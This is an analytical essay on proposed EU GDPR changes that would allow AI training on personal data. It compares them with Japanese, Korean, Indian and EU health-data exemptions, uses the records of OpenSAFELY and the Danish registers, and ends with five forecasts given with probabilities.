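So noyb's claim is wrong as a description of the law. The weaker claim it sometimes makes instead, that AI companies would usually win the balancing test, is more plausible. noyb's *KI* (2026), on the leaked draft, says both that no case-by-case balancing would be needed and that the balance would favour AI in almost all cases. EDRi similarly worried that the Commission's version might create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable.

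A recital in the GDPR already names direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, and marketers still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. But judges would probably give more weight to an article than to a recital. A company could argue that legislators wouldn't have written a special article for AI unless they thought the interest was particularly strong. Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that Article 88bis gives AI no extra weight in the balance. If industry objected to that sentence, it would undermine the claim that the article is only a clarification.

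noyb is right that the safeguards in Article 88bis are thin. The article refers to the right to object and to the general duty to take appropriate measures, both of which already exist. There may be one small gain. Today the right to object covers mainly uses that rest on legitimate interest or a public task, but Cornelißen reports that the mandate extends it to AI uses on any legal basis. That doesn't make up for losing the unconditional right.

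ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of teachers' unions, warns that the article would let education technology companies train AI on pupils' data. The unions regret that the leaked draft dropped the Commission's explicit protection for children, although they accept that Article 6(1)(f) still singles children out. Their fear about school records is only partly justified, because even with a legal basis for training, a company would still be bound by purpose limitation and need to show that the training was compatible with the reason a school collected the data. That protection would be much weaker if the company could call the training research.

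#### How Germany voted

noyb wrote that the Council approved the mandate "with the support of Germany", but in Rudl's account Germany was one of the three countries that voted against it. The accounts seem to be about different things. Germany's vote was on the whole package, and it objected to the treatment of trade secrets and cookies and to the lack of an impact assessment. On AI, noyb reported in September that Germany wanted to go further than the Irish draft and limit people's rights to information and correction. So Germany apparently voted against the mandate but in favour of easier AI training.

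### Sensitive data left in training sets

The exception for sensitive data could matter more than Article 88bis, because it would change what the GDPR permits. At present, a developer can use sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a blogger's post about her own diabetes. If she writes about her sister's diabetes, the developer needs some other exception, and often none applies. Any large collection of web pages contains posts of both kinds.

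In April, the Council limited the Commission's proposed exception to cases where the controller doesn't intend to use sensitive data but some is included anyway. This would cover a newspaper archive that mentions a few people's illnesses, but not a collection of doctors' notes, because the information about illnesses is the reason for using the notes.

According to Cornelißen, the October mandate requires a company that finds sensitive data to delete them. If it can't for technical reasons, it has to keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This is a sensible standard for data that nobody wanted, but it leaves three problems.

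First, the duty to delete applies to what the company finds, so a company that searches carelessly will have less to delete. The Council's drafts also require technical and organisational measures, which regulators could use to insist on a proper search.

Chatbot conversations are also a difficult case, because a developer may not want to know about its users' depression or sexuality but knows that many will mention them. If predictable data count as incidental, the exception will cover some of the most private text people write. Regulators should probably treat such data as expected and ask the developer to get explicit consent.

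The last problem is models with public weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can block some outputs with a filter. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the company can't keep a memorised diagnosis from third parties. It would need evidence that the model hadn't memorised such data, and the tests for that are imperfect.

Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, called the Commission's changes to the rules on sensitive data highly problematic because the exceptions would open up data especially prone to discriminatory use. Denmark, by contrast, complained that the Council's narrower version, too, had removed much of the simplification.

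### Where the EU reform stands

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Rijo reports more than 1,000 amendments and, by noyb's count, the European People's Party tabled 248 that would weaken privacy. The June draft report by Parliament's two lead committees mostly kept the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

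EU leaders had wanted to settle all the simplification packages by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This package will miss that date. For now, developers must still satisfy the three-step test without either new article. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, this is often difficult in practice, even though regulators accept AI development as a legitimate interest.

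*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, who would have to apply the new rule. About 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent, and 20% supported it. The survey is small and covers one industry, and the question doesn't capture how far current law already allows this.

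### Exemptions elsewhere

Japan, South Korea and India have chosen different ways to relax their laws. The EU also has a separate law on health data, which permits AI training under stricter conditions than the GDPR amendments would.

| Provision and status | Who may use it | Which data | Safeguard | Who checks | Can people object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR legitimate interest, in force | Any controller except public authorities doing their official tasks | Personal data, with a further exception for sensitive data | Necessity, balancing and measures to limit harm | The controller, then a regulator | Yes, for reasons of their own, though the controller may have compelling grounds to refuse |
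| Article 88bis and the sensitive-data exception, Council position only | Controllers that develop or operate AI | As above, plus incidental sensitive data | As above, plus deletion or blocking of sensitive data | As above | As above |
| Japan's amendments, approved by the cabinet in April 2026 | Organisations that produce statistics or develop AI of a similar kind | Personal data from other organisations, and sensitive data already public | Written agreement, published details, no other use and no onward sharing | The parties, then the regulator | No specific right to opt out |
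| South Korea's AI provision, passed in August 2026 | Developers of AI in the public interest | Personal data they already hold lawfully | Case-by-case conditions | The regulator, in advance | Unclear |
| India's research exemption, due to apply from May 2027 | Anyone doing research, archiving or statistics | Any personal data the work needs | Standards in the rules, and no decisions about individuals | The user, with no advance review | No |
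| European Health Data Space, most reuse rules from March 2029 | Anyone with a permit | Health records, registries and other health data | Secure environment, banned purposes and published results | A national health data body, in advance | Yes, without giving reasons, subject to national exceptions |

#### Japan

Japanese law is already fairly permissive about ordinary personal information. A company generally has to state its purpose but doesn't need consent to collect the information. However, it usually needs consent to collect sensitive information or to give personal data to another organisation.

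The amendments lift both consent requirements when the data are used only to produce statistics, or for AI development that counts as similar to producing statistics. Two hospitals could, for example, give scans to a company that trains software to spot tumours, without asking each patient. The hospitals and the company would have to publish who they were and what they were doing, and agree in writing that the data were only for this purpose. The company couldn't use the scans for anything else or pass them on.

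The comparison with statistics works for a model that learns only general patterns, but some language models can reproduce a patient's notes, which a table of cancer rates can't. The exemption will therefore depend on how the regulator decides which AI projects resemble statistics. The regulator should ask developers to test for memorisation before they release a model, since an agreement not to share the data is of little use if the model's output can reveal them.

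#### South Korea

South Korea already lets companies use pseudonymised data for research without consent. The new provision covers AI projects where pseudonymisation would spoil the data. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, want street video with people's faces intact, because a face shows which way a pedestrian is looking. The regulator had already allowed some companies to use such video through temporary permits.

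Under the proposals behind the amendment, a developer would have to show that anonymous or pseudonymised data would not be enough, that the project served the public interest and that the risk to people was low. The regulator would review the project in advance. This is a stronger check than Article 88bis, under which the company makes the initial decision itself. But it would be hard to apply to web scraping, because a regulator that can examine a fleet's video recordings can't examine billions of pages about people it knows nothing about.

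The amendment's main uncertainty is what "public interest" means. A safer car benefits pedestrians as well as its manufacturer, and most companies could make a similar claim about a general chatbot.

#### India

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023* exempts personal data that an organisation needs for research, archiving or statistics. The organisation must not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and it must follow standards in the rules that the government published in November 2025. The standards require it to use the data lawfully, take no more than it needs, keep them accurate and secure, and hold them no longer than necessary. They don't require ethics review, publication or pseudonymisation. Most of the Act is due to take effect in May 2027.

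The Act doesn't define research. It also has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, so a company must usually rely on consent or one of a short list of permitted uses. A developer in India will therefore have a stronger reason than one in Europe to claim its training is research. If the claim succeeds, people lose the right to have their data corrected or erased, and a regulator can't order the developer to explain a balancing test because there isn't one.

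Many developers won't need the exemption for web data, because the Act doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves. A blogger's account of her own illness falls outside the Act, but her account of her sister's illness does not. Developers can't reliably separate the two across billions of pages, so some will probably claim the research exemption for everything.

#### The European Health Data Space

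The EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space explicitly permits organisations to use health data to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems. The work must be part of scientific research in health or care that benefits people such as patients or health professionals. Companies can apply on the same terms as universities.

An applicant explains its project to a national health data access body, which can grant a permit. Hospitals and other data holders must then supply the data, normally in anonymous form, or pseudonymised if the applicant shows that it needs data in that form. The applicant works in a secure environment and may not try to identify anyone. The regulation bans some purposes, such as advertising, insurance decisions that harm the person concerned and the development of addictive products. The applicant must publish its results, generally within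 18 months.

Patients can opt out of this reuse at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Member states may override an opt-out for certain important public-interest projects, mainly those of public bodies. An opt-out doesn't undo work that a permit holder has already done, so it helps most before a model's training starts.

The regulation lets users take only non-personal data out of the secure environment, so a company that wants to sell a model trained there has to show that the model contains no personal data. The regulation leaves open how to show this. The natural test is the one the EDPB already uses to decide whether a model is anonymous. If a model failed, the company couldn't take it out of the environment. The health data bodies have until 2029 to decide how much testing they will require, and they should ideally publish the requirements before developers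 start designing their models.

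## How far the record carries over to AI training

Article 88bis and the other new AI provisions have almost no record of their own, so any forecast has to draw on the older exemptions. The pessimistic forecast goes like this:

1. Where an exemption had a vague boundary, valuable data and weak checking, people stretched it.
2. Exemptions for AI training have the same three features.
3. Nothing offsets them.
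4. So people will stretch the exemptions for AI training too.

The conclusion follows only if people usually stretched such exemptions, and a collection of scandals can't show that.

### The exemptions that caused no trouble

The hospital records that went to actuaries, the Royal Free transfer, Iruda, Cambridge Analytica and Foresight all became controversial because a journalist, a doctor or a user noticed something. Projects that kept to their terms made no headlines, and nobody seems to have counted them. medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a searchable version of the official list, could show how many NHS releases there were but not how many went wrong. It names 256 organisations whose projects have ignored patients' opt-outs since 2018, but the opt-out rules allow exceptions, so that isn't a count of misuse. Some failures also go undetected, which makes the record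 look better than it is. UK Biobank learned that people were selling its data only because a stranger told it.

It also matters whether one counts the exemptions that are stretched or the projects that stretch them. If 2,000 projects rely on an exemption, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stretching it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. It is therefore safe to forecast that someone will stretch almost any popular exemption, including a well-run one. A useful forecast has to cover how often this will happen, how much harm it will do and who will notice.

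#### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is the best comparison with Foresight, because both used English GP records that the government had opened up for Covid-19 research. The Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that builds the software, counted 181 projects from 30 organisations in *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025). The Royal Anniversary Trust's *University of Oxford* gives a figure of over 200 projects.

According to OpenSAFELY, an analysis goes through four steps:

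1. The researcher writes code using dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes nobody.
2. The platform runs the code on pseudonymised records inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the companies that already store them for GPs.
3. A public log records the run.
4. The researcher sees only summary results, and two trained people must approve these before they leave.

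In an ordinary secure environment, researchers can usually open the dataset itself through a remote desktop, according to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper by the developers of the platform of that name. The sellers of UK Biobank data started with that kind of access. OpenSAFELY users never have a patient's record on screen to copy. Anyone can also look up who ran what in the platform's *Logs* (2026), which list requests with the researchers' names. The request numbers had passed 26,000 by June 2026.

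No misuse of patient records through OpenSAFELY appears to have become public, but the platform has had faults. It must leave out patients who have registered an opt-out with their GP. If someone moved from a practice that used TPP's software to one that used Optum's and then opted out, the old record at TPP did not show the opt-out. OpenSAFELY responded by excluding the 6.1 million people who had left a TPP practice since 2009 for reasons other than death. The team warned that this would skew studies, because young people move more often and because excluding people who moved while keeping those who died makes death rates look higher.

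The public log would not have exposed this fault, because it shows the code but not whose records the code read. But the team found the problem, published it and accepted worse data in the meantime. In an earlier failure, a supplier's coding error caused the NHS to ignore patients' opt-outs for more than three years before anyone noticed, according to The Register's *'Coding' cockup blamed for NHS cough-up of confidential info against patients' wishes* (2018).

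Under OpenSAFELY's *Incident Management Policy*, staff and users report breaches and near misses to a team that passes them to NHS England. The policy doesn't provide for a public list, so outsiders still can't see everything, and the platform's clean record depends partly on NHS England's willingness to disclose problems.

OpenSAFELY's purpose has widened as well. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) lists the new purposes, which include research and clinical audit on any health topic. The pilot ends on 31 March 2027 unless ministers extend it. GP practices have to activate the wider service, and more than 80% were agreeing to do so in January 2026, according to the minutes of its oversight group (OpenSAFELY, 2026). In April, NHS England asked a public panel whether to admit commercial users (NHS England, *Health and Social Care Data Public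 Panel minutes and action notes*, 2026). The oversight group includes the BMA and medConfidential, two of Foresight's critics, so the people most likely to object to changes hear about them beforehand.

OpenSAFELY's task is easier than that of a platform for AI would be. Its users take away tables and graphs, which two people can check, and its release tool restricts very large files. The team has an outline design for a secure environment for AI on health records, but in October 2025 it saw "no obvious funding opportunities" in the UK (OpenSAFELY, 2025).

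#### The Nordic population registers

The registers behind the Danish vaccine study are older and larger. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, has let researchers analyse individual records on its premises since the 1980s and remotely since the early 2000s. More than 500 institutions now have access, with over 2,000 projects and 4,000 active users, according to *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025). Some of these institutions are companies and consultancies.

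*Whiplash(-like) injury diagnoses and co-morbidities* reports a study that did not need patients' consent because Danish law let a public authority give permission instead. Statistics Denmark replaced each personal number with a random one used only for that project. The researchers worked on the agency's server, could not download any dataset and took away only aggregate results.

Approval requirements differ in the neighbouring countries. Swedish researchers need permission from an ethics board and from the authorities that own the registers, according to *Antiseizure medication use during pregnancy and risk of ASD and ADHD*. In Norway during the pandemic, researchers linked records on the whole population through encrypted identity numbers for *Post-covid medical complaints following infection with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron vs Delta variants*, and an ethics committee decided that the work didn't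 need its review.

Denmark's sanctions are unusually strong. Under Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules*, a breach can lead to the suspension of a researcher's entire institution. The Danish health data authority's guidance, *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater*, explains that a serious breach suggests the institution hasn't taken its own responsibility seriously. Because a suspension would also cut off colleagues' access to data, it could deter a professor who might ignore a warning letter.

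Most of the evidence that the system has worked comes from the people who run it. A paper for the UN's statistical commission for Europe reported "no severe violation" of the Danish rules (UNECE, 2003). Statistics Denmark's *Datasikkerhedsregler under Specialeordningen* has an annex on typical breaches and separates mild from serious cases, so breaches do happen, but there seems to be no published count. *Population attitudes towards research use of health care registries*, a Finnish survey, calls the risk of a breach "minimal" with appropriate safeguards, but doesn't give a rate either.

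Denmark's worst known failures happened outside the research servers. In 2015 a Danish health institute posted two unencrypted discs with health data on more than five million people to Statistics Denmark, and the letter went to a Chinese visa office by mistake. In 2014 reporters had revealed that a database of GP records, set up to improve the care of a few chronic diseases, was collecting far more diagnoses than the law allowed. The authorities deleted the database. Denmark respects its registers, but it could still stretch a rule when the data flowed through a less closely supervised channel.

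#### What the working systems had

| | OpenSAFELY | Danish research servers | UK Biobank before April 2026 | Foresight | Iruda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the project beforehand | NHS England, with GP advisers | A public authority | UK Biobank | A research charity, under a general agreement | Nobody outside the company |
| Could users take records away? | No | Not under the rules | Yes, in modified files | No | The company already had them |
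| Who checked the results? | Two people, before release | Staff, who could inspect logged results | Nobody, until publication | NHS staff, before release | Nobody |
| Could the public see what each project did? | Yes, run by run | No | Only in outline | No | No |

The Danish servers have worked without a public log, so one may not be essential. The systems that worked combined outside approval of each project with control over what left the system, and each failed case lacked at least one of these. UK Biobank approved projects but didn't control exports. Foresight's data stayed in place, but the advisers had reviewed only the general agreement. Five cases can't prove that this combination made the difference. Enforcement may also matter, since Statistics Denmark authorises institutions within Denmark, where its sanctions are effective, while UK Biobank admitted researchers from around the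 world.

The first premise therefore needs weakening. The exemptions were often stretched where nobody outside the project both approved the particular use and controlled what came out of it. Valuable data and a loosely worded purpose didn't lead to this by themselves, as the Danish registers show. Their data is extremely valuable, and "research" is a vague purpose.

### Does AI training have the same features?

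The new provisions differ a lot in whether anyone checks a project before it starts. A health data body will approve each project under the European Health Data Space, and South Korea's regulator will review projects in advance. Under Article 88bis and India's research exemption, the developer decides first and a regulator may look later. The record therefore gives much more reason for pessimism about Article 88bis and India's exemption than about health data permits.

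Training on web data is less worrying than the older cases in some ways. The data are vast and mostly public, and nobody at the company is trying to look up a particular person. Cambridge Analytica wanted profiles of identifiable voters, and Iruda replied with sentences that real women had written. A developer also loses almost nothing by leaving out one person's posts, so it has little reason to resist doing so. These points are much weaker for chatbot conversations, which aren't public, and for doctors' notes, which a model can memorise.

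Other differences make mistakes harder to correct in AI training. A hospital that wrongly shares a dataset can ask for it back, and Scatter Lab could switch off its chatbot, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies. The commercial value is also far greater. A company that has spent hundreds of millions on a training run will resist a finding that it should have left out part of the data, and a regulator will hesitate to order the destruction of a model that millions of people use.

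The harm to each person is small even though the company's gain is large, so few individuals will have enough at stake to sue, as Iruda's users found. Most complaints will therefore have to come from organisations.

### What scholars have written

Legal scholars have two opposite worries about research exemptions for AI. Their main example is the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products and exempts those built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act is separate from the GDPR but raises the same question about where research stops.

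*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) concentrates on companies that might exploit the exemption through "avoision", conduct somewhere between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It warns that firms could claim the exemption while keeping the knowledge to themselves. Its evidence on data is that research-only datasets have reached commercial products, sometimes deliberately. That evidence is real, but it comes from the same record of face and image datasets that the pessimistic argument starts from, so it doesn't add independent support.

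In a talk announced in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Liane Colonna of Stockholm University argued that the exemption ignored how public and private bodies now work together. That could let them choose whichever rule is lighter. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) accepts that published university work counts as research under the GDPR, but finds private technology firms much harder to classify.

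*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that honest researchers will fall outside the exemption. Under its reading, a university may use an experimental model in-house, but uploading the model for others can count as placing it on the market. This would push academics towards secrecy, which makes research harder to distinguish from product development.

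*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds an ambiguity in the Act's research exemption that could help companies. The exemption refers to a system "or" a model, so if a laboratory builds a research tool on a general commercial model, it isn't clear whether the tool's research purpose could also take the commercial model outside the Act. The paper also notes that the Act separates scientific research from product-oriented research, while the GDPR's recital describes research more broadly. The same work could therefore count as research under the GDPR but as product development under the AI Act.

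In 2021 the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops described "function creep" as a change in what a data system does that is too gradual to notice as it happens but large enough to be contested. The pandemic GP records fit this description, which helps explain how exemptions widen over time. But none of these works counts exemptions or compares those that widened with those that didn't, so they make the mechanism plausible without showing how often it occurs.

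### Does anything offset the weaknesses?

AI developers face some pressures that Scatter Lab and the Royal Free did not. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so the penalty can grow with the value of the model. The largest developers are few and well known, and campaign groups such as noyb read their privacy notices closely. The balancing test would also still apply under Article 88bis.

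These pressures depend on someone finding out, and the Council's mandate would make that harder. Companies must currently report a data breach to the regulator unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to Cornelißen, the mandate would require a report only where the risk is high and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. A regulator might then never learn of a small leak from a training set.

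Developers might also not stretch the new exemptions because they may not need to. Europol got a wider law before its deadline for deleting data arrived, and the US Congress lifted the census's promise of confidentiality before officials handed over names. If legislators make AI provisions broad enough, companies can do what critics fear without breaking the law. Few violations would then be weak evidence that the law protects people well.

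### Five predictions

The predictions below, with their rough probabilities, are the author's inferences from this record. Each comes with an observation that would refute it.

1. **The words "in the context of" will end up in court (75%).** noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) objects that any project with "some 'AI' component" could qualify. Cornelißen describes a narrower scope, the development and operation of an AI system or model, but "operation" could still cover a bank that feeds ten years of customer records into a scoring tool. If Article 88bis becomes law with this wording, a court or data protection authority will have to rule on such a use within three years of its taking effect. The prediction fails if no published decision in that time turns on those words.

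2. **A commercial developer in India will claim the research exemption (65%).** India has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, so the research label is worth more there than in Europe. By May 2029, two years after the exemption is due to apply, at least one developer will have publicly relied on it to train a model for sale. The prediction fails if no privacy notice, court filing or official decision shows this by then. A delay in the Act would move the date.

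3. **Outsiders will find the violations (80%).** From 2027 on, journalists, researchers, campaigners or users will be the first to expose at least two of the first three publicly confirmed cases in which a developer broke the conditions of an exemption for AI training. The prediction fails if regulators' inspections or the developers' own reports reveal two of the three.

4. **No European regulator will make a company destroy a frontier model (85%).** Regulators will prefer fines, filters and promises about the next model. One deletion order that a developer actually carries out before the end of 2030, covering the weights of a model on general sale, would refute this.

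5. **OpenSAFELY's boundary will hold (80%).** If the service continues, NHS England will not have to stop any project before the end of 2028 because its code had already run for a purpose outside the directions, even if commercial users join. One such case would refute the prediction and weaken the argument that approving each project and controlling its results can make up for a broad purpose.
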